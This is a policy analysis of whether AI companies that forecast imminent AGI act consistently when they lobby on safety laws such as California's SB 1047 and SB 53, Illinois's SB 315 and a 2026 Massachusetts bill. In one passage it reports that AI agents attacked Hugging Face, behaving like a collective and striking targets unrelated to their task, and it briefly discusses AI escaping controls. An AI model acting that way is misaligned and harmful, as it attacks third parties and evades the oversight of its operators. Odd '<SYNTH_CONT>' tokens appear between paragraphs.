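Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusers, and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models for others to use and modify. Andreessen Horowitz had holdings in nearly 100 AI companies when it wrote to Wiener. A financial motive is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them, as it is for the AI companies.

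### The replies to the accusation

Amodei answered Sacks a week after the October 2025 post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. This is a strong reply, because a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. Amodei exaggerated a little in saying that the law applied only to the very largest companies, since smaller frontier developers have some duties too.

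He also said that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This is less convincing, because Anthropic could want many startups to build products on its models and still want none to train competing frontier models.

The other reply is that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the bill that was supposed to help large companies like them. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that this proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". Its author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, but the companies' opposition is on the public record. Three nonprofits officially co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

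This is good evidence that SB 1047 was not a plot by the large companies, but it doesn't show that they would oppose every rule that hurts their rivals. A company might dislike SB 1047 because of its fines and still welcome a licensing system.

### The bind

A company that forecasts AGI can therefore expect some critics to call it inconsistent if it opposes a safety law, and others to call it self-serving if it supports one. Both groups can cite Anthropic's conduct. According to Goldman, Amodei said on a podcast in June 2024 that the kind of regulation in SB 1047 came too early. In October 2025, Sacks attacked Anthropic over its part in state regulation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy about both sides, since Anthropic voiced fear while raising billions and Sacks alleged capture though he came from the technology industry himself.

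Each accusation can be reasonable, but opposing a law and supporting the same law cannot both be evidence of insincerity. Suppose that half of all AI companies are insincere, and that 80 percent of the insincere ones oppose a certain law, compared with 40 percent of the sincere ones. The rest support it. The chance that a company is insincere then rises from 50 to 67 percent if it opposes the law and falls to 25 percent if it supports it. With other numbers, supporting the law could be evidence of insincerity, but opposing it would then be evidence of sincerity.

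A company can deserve both accusations if they concern different laws. A selfish company would oppose a law that mainly burdened itself and support one that mainly burdened its competitors. To judge a company, critics therefore have to look at the details of each law.

### Telling the cases apart

Three questions about a law can help to separate sincere support from capture, and outsiders can answer all of them without reading anyone's mind.

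| Question | Suggests capture | Suggests sincere support |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Rivals pay more for their size, or wait longer | The company that backs the law bears most of it |
| Who wrote it? | The company wrote its existing practices into the law, or weakened its own duties | Others wrote it, or the company's changes made its own duties stricter |
| Who checks? | The company reports on itself | An outside body checks, and the company cannot control it |

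SB 53 imposed no duties on most startups, so it added little to their costs. Anthropic had the full set of duties, with revenue running at $7 billion a year when Amodei defended the law, 14 times the threshold. The evidence on whether the law was written to suit Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic already had the kind of safety framework that the law requires, but so did the other major developers. The law doesn't require audits, so Anthropic's support for it shows little about whether the company accepts outside checks.

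Anthropic's record on SB 1047 looks worse, because it influenced amendments, reported by Campus Technology, that made the bill easier on itself. But the amendments made the bill easier on every other developer too, so they are not evidence of a plan to shut out rivals.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal is the most open to criticism because OpenAI wrote it and the scheme would have been voluntary, though rivals could have joined too. It resembles the weak regulation that most experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared, not the strict regulation that Sacks warns about.

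A proposal can also subject large companies to outside checks while costing them relatively little. The 2026 proposals from the heads of the leading companies would all require outside testing of frontier models. But Axios noted that the large companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups would find it much harder. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones, for example by exempting less capable models. Legislators can check whether a proposal does this by reading where it sets its thresholds.

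The hardest case is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Amodei argues that open models are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot withdraw or update a model after releasing it. If he is right, a fair rule might burden open developers more than it burdens Anthropic, but the extra burden should match the extra danger. A rule that restricted only open models able to help build a biological weapon could meet that standard. A rule that also restricted open models weaker than those that have been safely available for years would look much more like regulatory capture.

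## Which companies have both forecast AGI soon and opposed a safety law

The AI companies took different sides on the same bills and gave different reasons, so a fair test of the inconsistency charge has to consider each one separately, though critics often direct it at them as a group. Most of the evidence up to the end of 2025 concerns California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

### The forecasts

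By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI was close. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected their statements that February. Google DeepMind's Hassabis said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Anthropic's Amodei was "relatively confident" that within two or three years people would see models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything". OpenAI's Altman wrote that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". According to The New York Times, he also told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's new term, which ends in January 2029.

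*The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying in February 2025 that AI smarter than all humans combined would arrive around 2029 or 2030. He put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 percent.

These forecasts do not all use the same definition of AGI. Hassabis meant a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work. Axios also suspected that "a few years" was a convenient date, close enough to excite people but far enough away for them to forget the promise. That may be right, but a company could hardly use it as a defense without admitting that it had not meant the forecast seriously.

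Other executives avoided the subject. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in mid-2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Treating Hassabis's forecast as Google's official view is therefore a little unfair, but he runs the lab that builds Google's most advanced models and is better placed than Pichai to judge when AGI might arrive.

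Altman, Hassabis and Musk made these statements after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, which somewhat complicates the critics' case. But their views had probably not changed much in a few months, and Lovely had already written in August 2024 that the top companies thought human-level AI could arrive within five years. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That statement shows that they took the danger seriously, but it contains no forecast of when AGI would arrive.

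### OpenAI

In May 2023 Altman urged Congress to regulate AI (Fortune, 2024). He proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, which is stricter than any state AI law signed since. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for a weaker AI Act. Among other things, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself.

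These positions can be consistent, because someone can want strict rules for a dangerous future system and light ones for a fairly harmless existing one. Altman wanted licenses only for models above a certain level of ability, and GPT-3, released in 2020, was far weaker than the models he was worried about.

OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. That August it opposed SB 1047, arguing mainly that frontier models were a federal matter. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested testing this objection by asking whether OpenAI would support an identical bill in Congress, enforced by federal agencies and the Justice Department. If it would not, then its real objection to SB 1047 was something else.

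Congress never considered that bill, but Lehane's March 2025 request for a purely voluntary federal scheme suggests that OpenAI would not have supported it. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be disastrous. SB 1047 did not require such approval, so he could have opposed prior approval and still supported a federal version of SB 1047, but he did not propose one.

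Altman's two appearances in the Senate are the clearest reversal in OpenAI's record. In 2023 he asked for licensing, which is a form of government approval, and by 2025 he was warning against that kind of rule. He had become more confident about AGI in the meantime, which should have made him keener on licensing if the approach of AGI is a reason for binding rules. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since by 2025 Chinese developers looked like closer competitors and OpenAI had released several more models without a catastrophe. Critics can still fairly ask him which of his 2023 beliefs he gave up, and whether the forecast was one of them.

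### OpenAI's letter on SB 53

In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom about the AI rules California was considering. He did not name SB 53 but plainly had it in mind. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. It had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, test its models for abilities that affect national security. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or made an agreement with a federal agency like CAISI.

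The EU code covers much of the same ground as SB 53, and the EU can fine a company that breaks the law behind it. CAISI, by contrast, is not a regulator, and agreements with it are voluntary. A developer that signed one could have met California's requirements without publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents to the state or protecting whistleblowers.

Even the European route had gaps. A company could sign the code and then break it, and California would have had to rely on European officials to notice and act. It could also apply the code only to the models it offers in Europe. SB 53 always requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas the code calls for publication only where necessary for certain purposes.

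Lehane mostly repeated OpenAI's earlier arguments about conflicting rules, federal expertise in national security, and competition with China. He added that California might create an AI version of its Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for delaying construction.

He wrote that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", which is nearly the opposite of saying that nobody knows yet what to require. He did not call the rules premature or the dangers speculative.

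The complaint about support fits OpenAI much better than the complaint about timing, which fits badly even though the company's forecast and its letter on SB 53 were only seven months apart. OpenAI asked for licenses in 2023, for federal rules instead of state ones in 2024, and for a voluntary federal scheme and then an alternative to California's rules in 2025. It can defend each request separately, but a legislator who had followed all four would have had trouble naming a new American safety duty that OpenAI would accept.

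The best evidence on OpenAI's side is that it signed the EU code, which is tied to a binding law with large fines. But OpenAI had to obey that law, the AI Act, anyway to keep selling its models in Europe, and signing the code was probably the safest way to comply.

The complaint about promises also has some merit. Wiener said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 would write into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lehane was therefore asking for a way around a law that mostly required what OpenAI had already promised. But he asked for an alternative way to comply rather than a veto, which was milder than OpenAI's campaign against SB 1047.

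### Google and Meta

Google told California legislators in 2024 that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) attributes very similar words to Meta. When Newsom vetoed the bill, a Google spokesperson thanked him for helping California build "responsible AI tools" and said the company looked forward to working with him and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards", according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*.

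Google could consistently believe that AGI is a handful of years away and that the bill would drive developers out of California. But Hassabis had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and a less favorable business climate in one state seems minor next to that. To oppose the bill on this ground, Google would need to think that the bill would do very little to prevent a catastrophe or would do enormous damage to the industry.

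The big companies could also have endorsed the parts of the bill that had nothing to do with testing models. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about its whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters to legislators, and Google declined to comment on them. Lofgren supported those protections, though she opposed the bill just as firmly. The companies' silence is weak evidence that they don't really want regulation, since a company that does but dislikes one part of a bill could easily endorse other parts.

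Meta's position changed more than Google's. In June 2024 it told Wiener that the bill would deter AI innovation and discourage open releases of models like its Llama. Its chief scientist, LeCun, did not expect AGI soon, so critics could not accuse Meta of contradicting a forecast. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was now in sight, which gave critics at least a forecast to cite.

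In the same month Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond what the AI Act required. This is a weaker example of inconsistency than it looks, because the code is an optional way of showing compliance with the Act, which Meta still had to obey. Its reasons also did not depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. The best criticism of Meta is that OpenAI, which faced the same uncertainties, found the code acceptable.

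Zuckerberg also had a theory of safety that could justify opposing some rules. According to Pillay, he argued in January 2025 that the best way to keep AI under control was to make it "pretty equally distributed", and cited open-source models. If he is right, a law that discourages companies from releasing open models makes the world more dangerous, especially if AGI is near. The theory is open to dispute, but it is consistent with his forecast.

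Meta had also shown it was willing to withhold products over regulation. In her August 2024 letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cites Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of European rules. This somewhat supports the prediction that companies would have kept models out of California under SB 1047. Meta made the decision a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

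### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic came closest to fitting the strict inconsistency charge, though only for a few weeks. Amodei said on a podcast in June 2024 that such regulation was too early, and in a July letter Anthropic predicted catastrophic capabilities in the near future. Neither OpenAI nor Google made both claims in its own letters.

Anthropic explained that safety practices were too immature for the state to prescribe, but this did not satisfy everyone in the industry. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Vox reported that the letter disappointed safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

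In late August, after the legislature had adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It warned in the same letter that serious misuse of AI could occur within one to three years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. The blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says Anthropic "dithered" before supporting the bill. This slightly overstates Anthropic's support, since the company still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous.

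A year later Anthropic backed SB 53. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists it as a supporter and lists no other frontier developer on either side. Anthropic had kept its forecast and dropped the claim that it was too early for binding rules, which is how critics want a company to resolve the contradiction. But the rules had also become milder, so Anthropic's position changed less than it appears.

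Musk's support for SB 1047 was consistent with his predictions about AI. In August 2024, he said that California should pass the bill and that he had long advocated AI regulation. In February 2025, he said he had "always thought" AI would become much smarter than humans and an existential risk. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI, which was building frontier models.

### Opponents who made no forecast

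Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 as a burden on startups and open-source developers, but it did not claim that AGI was imminent. Lovely accused the firm of lying about the bill, for example by saying that developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it specified did not mean certainty. If Lovely is right, the firm misled people without contradicting itself.

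Andreessen Horowitz owned part of OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board, so the firm stood to profit from other people's forecasts of AGI. But investors often disagree with the companies they invest in, and a stake in OpenAI does not commit the firm to everything Sam Altman says.

A lobbyist told Lovely that Microsoft was officially neutral on SB 1047 but preferred a national law. KQED, however, names Microsoft among the opponents of AI legislation in Sacramento that year. Nadella has shown little interest in AGI, so Microsoft has no forecast of imminent AGI for its lobbying to contradict.

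Critics make a looser version of the charge against people like these. Lovely wrote that it was hard to argue both that AI will be as important as the industrial revolution and that it could not enable a catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay it was odd to think AI could be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape its controls. This argument doesn't depend on a date for AGI, so it applies to more people. It is also weaker, because electricity transformed the world without giving anyone a new way to kill millions of people. But the argument gets stronger as the promised benefits get more specific. Someone who expects AI to design new drugs, for example, needs a reason to think it could not help design a poison.

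### The result for each company

Judged only by what they said themselves up to the end of 2025, the companies compare as follows:

| Company | Forecast | Position on safety measures | Main reasons | Complaint that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2025: knows how to build AGI | Opposed SB 1047; sought other ways to comply with California's rules in 2025; agreed to sign the EU code | Federal role, duplicate rules, China | Support, and to some extent promises |
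| Google | January 2025: AGI in "a handful of years" (Hassabis) | Opposed SB 1047 | Harm to AI development in California | Promises |
| Meta | None in 2024; superintelligence "in sight" in July 2025 | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU code | No testing standards, harm to open models, legal uncertainty | Promises |
| Anthropic | August 2024: serious misuse in one to three years; January 2025: AI better than people at almost everything in two or three | Sought amendments to SB 1047, then leaned toward it; supported SB 53 | Safety practices too immature for the state to prescribe | Timing, in mid-2024 only |
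| xAI | February 2025: AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030 | Supported SB 1047 | AI needs regulation | None |
| Microsoft | None | Officially neutral on SB 1047 | Prefers a national law | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None | Opposed SB 1047 | Burden on startups and open-source developers | Only the looser version |

Google and Meta both made voluntary safety commitments and then opposed SB 1047, which would have made similar commitments mandatory, so the complaint about promises applies to them too. The complaint is only partly fair, as it is with OpenAI, because the bill went further than the promises did.

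### Who called the rules premature

Most of the people who called SB 1047 premature or its dangers speculative did not work for an AI developer. Trade associations did it most often:

- In March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".
- In May, SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, asked legislators to let NIST finish its safety standards before they considered rules based on them.
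- In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature, and a coalition of eight groups called the harms theoretical.
- At the end of August, SIIA and CTA (2024) told Newsom that there were no standards for measuring the risks of frontier models. CTA is the Consumer Technology Association.
- In September, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, joined 13 other associations in objecting to the regulation of "a technology that does not yet exist". They added that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

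Some legislators used the same language. Besides Lofgren's letter, the House Science Committee Democrats published another in August 2024, in which members of Congress criticized the bill's focus on speculative misuse. The closest the leading developers came to this language was Amodei's remark on the podcast and Meta's complaint that testing standards did not exist.

The pattern was already visible in June 2024, when the staff of a California Assembly committee listed 19 registered opponents of the bill, none of them a frontier developer. They included TechNet and Chamber of Progress, but also the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents makers of traffic barricades, who do not promote AGI to investors.

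Most of these groups were complaining about immature science, but CalChamber and its allies also meant that the danger was far away. They were right only in the narrow sense that no publicly known model was large enough to be covered by SB 1047, which would have applied only to models trained with roughly ten times as much computing as the most advanced models of the time. But Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that developers were expected to build such models soon. The companies preparing to train them were best placed to say how soon, and some of those companies belonged to the associations.

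CalChamber also told Newsom that it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps one based on the safety standards that NIST's AI Safety Institute had just released. That year the legislature passed SB 53, which was much milder than SB 1047. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, while Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Asking for amendments rather than a veto was some progress, but it was not the support that CalChamber had suggested it might give. In a February guide to business issues, CalChamber (2025) had repeated its line about a technology that does not yet exist, although Altman was by then saying that he knew how to build AGI.

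### Whether a company answers for its trade association

Lovely reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet in August 2024. In late August, Anthropic warned Newsom that serious misuse of AI could be one to three years away. About two weeks later, on September 6, TechNet contradicted Anthropic on the point Anthropic considered most urgent by signing CalChamber's letter to Newsom, which stated that the threats did not appear imminent.

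There are good reasons to hold companies responsible for what their trade associations say. Members give an association money and influence, and it can say things that would embarrass a company if the company said them itself. A company that warns the public about AGI while its association tells legislators not to worry benefits from both messages. Lovely suspected something like this when he wrote that some companies were letting trade associations speak for them.

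But a company might join an association such as TechNet for its work on taxes or immigration and disagree with it about AI. Chamber of Progress says in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for any of them individually. If that is true, Google and Meta, which it counted among its partners, did not approve the line about speculative fiction. They could still have disowned the line, or stopped funding the group if they believed its arguments were false.

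A sensible rule is to hold a company responsible for its trade group's statements if the subject is central to the company's business and the company has not publicly disagreed. AI safety is central to all four companies. Anthropic disagreed in its letter to Newsom, so it should not have to answer for TechNet's statements, though it can be asked why it remained a member. OpenAI is harder to judge because it opposed SB 1047, as TechNet did, but for a different reason, and it never said that the threats were far away.

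Google is the most exposed to the charge. Two associations that represented it had dismissed the danger as remote or imaginary, and when Newsom vetoed the bill, Google thanked him without distancing itself from their arguments. If those arguments count as Google's, the complaint about timing applies to Google after all, because Hassabis said four months later that AGI was probably a handful of years away. Meta welcomed the veto just as warmly, but it had no near-term forecast until 2025, when both associations resisted SB 53 within two months of Zuckerberg's announcement. That would be inconsistent only if the associations were still arguing that the danger was remote, rather than, for example, that the bill duplicated other rules.

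A contradiction between a company and its association is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a contradiction between two of the company's own statements, because the company may not have chosen the association's words. But when an association tells legislators that a threat is not imminent, they can still ask each member that builds frontier models whether it agrees. A company that expects AGI within a few years would have to say no or explain why AGI would not be dangerous.

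## Whether companies that call for regulation back the bills before them

Axios reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating the most powerful AI models within a span of about five weeks in the summer of 2026. After that, critics could hardly accuse them of calling every rule premature, and the dispute shifted to the bills legislators had already written and to whether the companies' lobbyists wanted the same things as their chief executives.

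### The three plans

Amodei's plan is the strictest. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model.

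Anthropic released a legislative framework with Dario Amodei's essay. Under the framework, developers would have to report on their risks at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, says that preemption should be "surgical" and leave matters such as child safety to the states.

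Amodei also explained why he had not asked for all this earlier. He repeated Anthropic's 2024 argument that an early law could easily have missed the real dangers, and added that when safety rules are a fixed list, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. So the company supported transparency laws first and waited for evidence.

This is a coherent answer to the complaint about timing, but another part of the essay undermines it. Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends continued for another year or two. If both are true, a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts drafting rules will probably finish too late. Amodei worried that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

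Hassabis proposed a body funded by the AI industry and similar to FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of sale. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets.

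| Plan | What would bind a developer | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: federal agency | Outside testing, security standards and incident reports, all required by law | Yes |
| Hassabis: industry-funded standards body | Nothing at first; reviews could become mandatory later | Only if the reviews became mandatory |
| Altman: international certifier | Certification standards | Indirectly, through access to markets and models |

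Altman's plan would put more pressure on companies that depend on other people's models than on OpenAI, which has its own. The threat of losing a market would affect OpenAI too, but only if governments were willing to carry it out.

OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal policy that would, among other things, strengthen CAISI, the federal office that tests models, and have it measure how far AI systems can improve themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for reading like a list of obligations when it is a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". The blueprint's most important requirements, such as evaluations for severe risks, could not take effect until other steps were complete.

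All three executives wanted national or international rules instead of a patchwork of state rules. A company gives up little by supporting such a plan before Congress takes it up.

### The calls to slow down

In September several people at the leading companies said that AI development was moving too fast. Pachocki wrote that once one understands how serious the stakes are, "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Axios).

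That weekend, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to control it. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He thought a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe.

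He had considered a pause pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
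3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require it of other companies. That is a real concession, since evaluators inside a company may find things it would rather hide. But the slowdown would come from the other two steps, which depend on rivals and governments.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asked why the industry should police itself at all. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it rare for the major labs to agree on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

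In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled. State legislators, however, had bills that could pass.

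### OpenAI's two Illinois bills

Early in 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm. This disappointed some OpenAI employees. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees raised concerns about some of the company's policy work and its political connections, and pressed Lehane about those connections at a tense meeting in May. In the weeks after the complaints about SB 3444, OpenAI dropped its support for the bill and endorsed SB 315, which became the Illinois audit law.

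The two bills would have changed a developer's incentives in opposite directions. SB 3444 would have reduced what a company might owe after a catastrophe, weakening its reason to prevent one. SB 315 makes the company pay an outsider to check whether it is keeping its safety promises. OpenAI's switch from the first bill to the second was substantive, because it had previously been hard to name a new American safety duty that the company would accept.

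How much credit OpenAI deserves for its endorsement depends on whether the bill would have passed without it. Lehane told Politico that Democratic states like Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was how. A company that expects a bill to pass regardless gives up little by endorsing it and gains some influence over the next one.

But OpenAI could have stayed quiet and let others oppose the audits. *Show Your Work*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress all opposed Illinois's SB 315, arguing that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards. The center considers this argument weak. It also says New York passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiations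 heavily influenced by industry. Opponents of the Illinois audits therefore had a recent example to follow.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico he would have predicted that OpenAI would push to make the Illinois law match New York's and California's, "without audits", and that he was pleasantly surprised by its endorsement. He had little reason to be generous, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But he said the company had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047, and had watered down the RAISE Act by pressing Governor Hochul to align it with California's law. He described its state lobbying before Illinois as "extremely reactive and haphazard" and the endorsement as more like a deliberate reset.

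Calvin usefully separates OpenAI's record from its latest decision. That record justifies some suspicion of what OpenAI next says it wants, but it doesn't show that the Illinois endorsement was insincere.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls the new strategy "reverse federalism". OpenAI tries to persuade several large states to pass nearly identical laws, which would then work as a national standard, instead of waiting for Congress to set one. Lehane modeled the plan on data privacy, where Congress never passed a comprehensive law and technology lobbyists persuaded many states to adopt similar ones. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because people could not sue companies for breaking them.

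Lehane said he and his colleagues had been particularly successful with governors, who worried that strict laws would cost their states some of the money from AI. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had an outsized role.

Asking states to copy one another's laws addresses the industry's complaint about conflicting rules without asking Congress to override state law. A year earlier, OpenAI had proposed that the federal government protect companies from state rules on frontier models. The newer strategy is much easier to defend because people in states that adopt the laws get some protection while they wait for Congress.

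But uniform laws can all be weak. If every state copies the same law, a state that wants more protection breaks the pattern, and OpenAI has a reason to oppose its bill whatever the bill contains. OpenAI does not treat uniformity as an absolute principle, though. It supported a stricter law in Illinois, which added audits to the rules in California and New York, but objected to one in Massachusetts a few months later.

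### The Massachusetts bill

Just after midnight on July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Senators added the strictest of these rules during the debate by adopting an amendment, listed as number 471 in state senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*.

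The text published by the Massachusetts Senate (2026) requires a large frontier developer to do three things:

- **Risk reports:** At least every 180 days, it must publish an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, with enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". The report must cover models that the company uses only internally if they are materially more capable than any it has released.
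- **Compliance audits:** Once a year, an outside auditor must check whether it has followed the law's other safety requirements, much as in Illinois.
- **Independent evaluations:** "Not less than once every 120 days", outside experts must assess the models themselves for each type of catastrophic risk.

The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. They would judge how far the models could automate AI research, and say whether they disagreed with anything in the developer's own risk report. They would then publish their findings, with limited redactions. The developer could pay them, but could not make the payment depend on the result.

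No other state requires such evaluations. The Massachusetts evaluator would judge how dangerous the model is, regardless of the developer's own framework, while the Illinois auditor checks only compliance. But *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed its AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report by The Information. In August, OpenAI's policy executives wrote to legislators that Massachusetts should consider a requirement like the one in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight" around the country.

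Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison is fair, but it supports the supporters' argument, because they are worried about the model itself. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own procedures learns little about whether its newest model could help someone attack a power grid.

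OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers that worried legislators. That would be a serious drawback, but the amendment requires evaluations at regular intervals and does not make developers wait for the results before releasing a model. The evaluations would take some staff time, and a damning report could embarrass a company into waiting. Neither is likely to cause a long delay for a model that the evaluators find safe.

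The objection that there are too few evaluators is better. In a July 7 letter, CCIA (2026) and the Software and Information Industry Association urged the Massachusetts House to reject an earlier amendment that would have required only annual audits. They wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" to carry out the audits and called the requirement "premature". They preferred the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which were studying the idea first.

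The Senate's text is meant to ease the shortage of evaluators by having the attorney general write standards for them, explore licensing and help new organizations enter the field. But the attorney general would have a year to produce the plan, and some developers might have to hire evaluators before it was ready. A later start date for the evaluations would fix that without dropping them. At least one candidate also exists already, since Anthropic named METR, a research organization, as the kind of evaluator it would admit to its offices.

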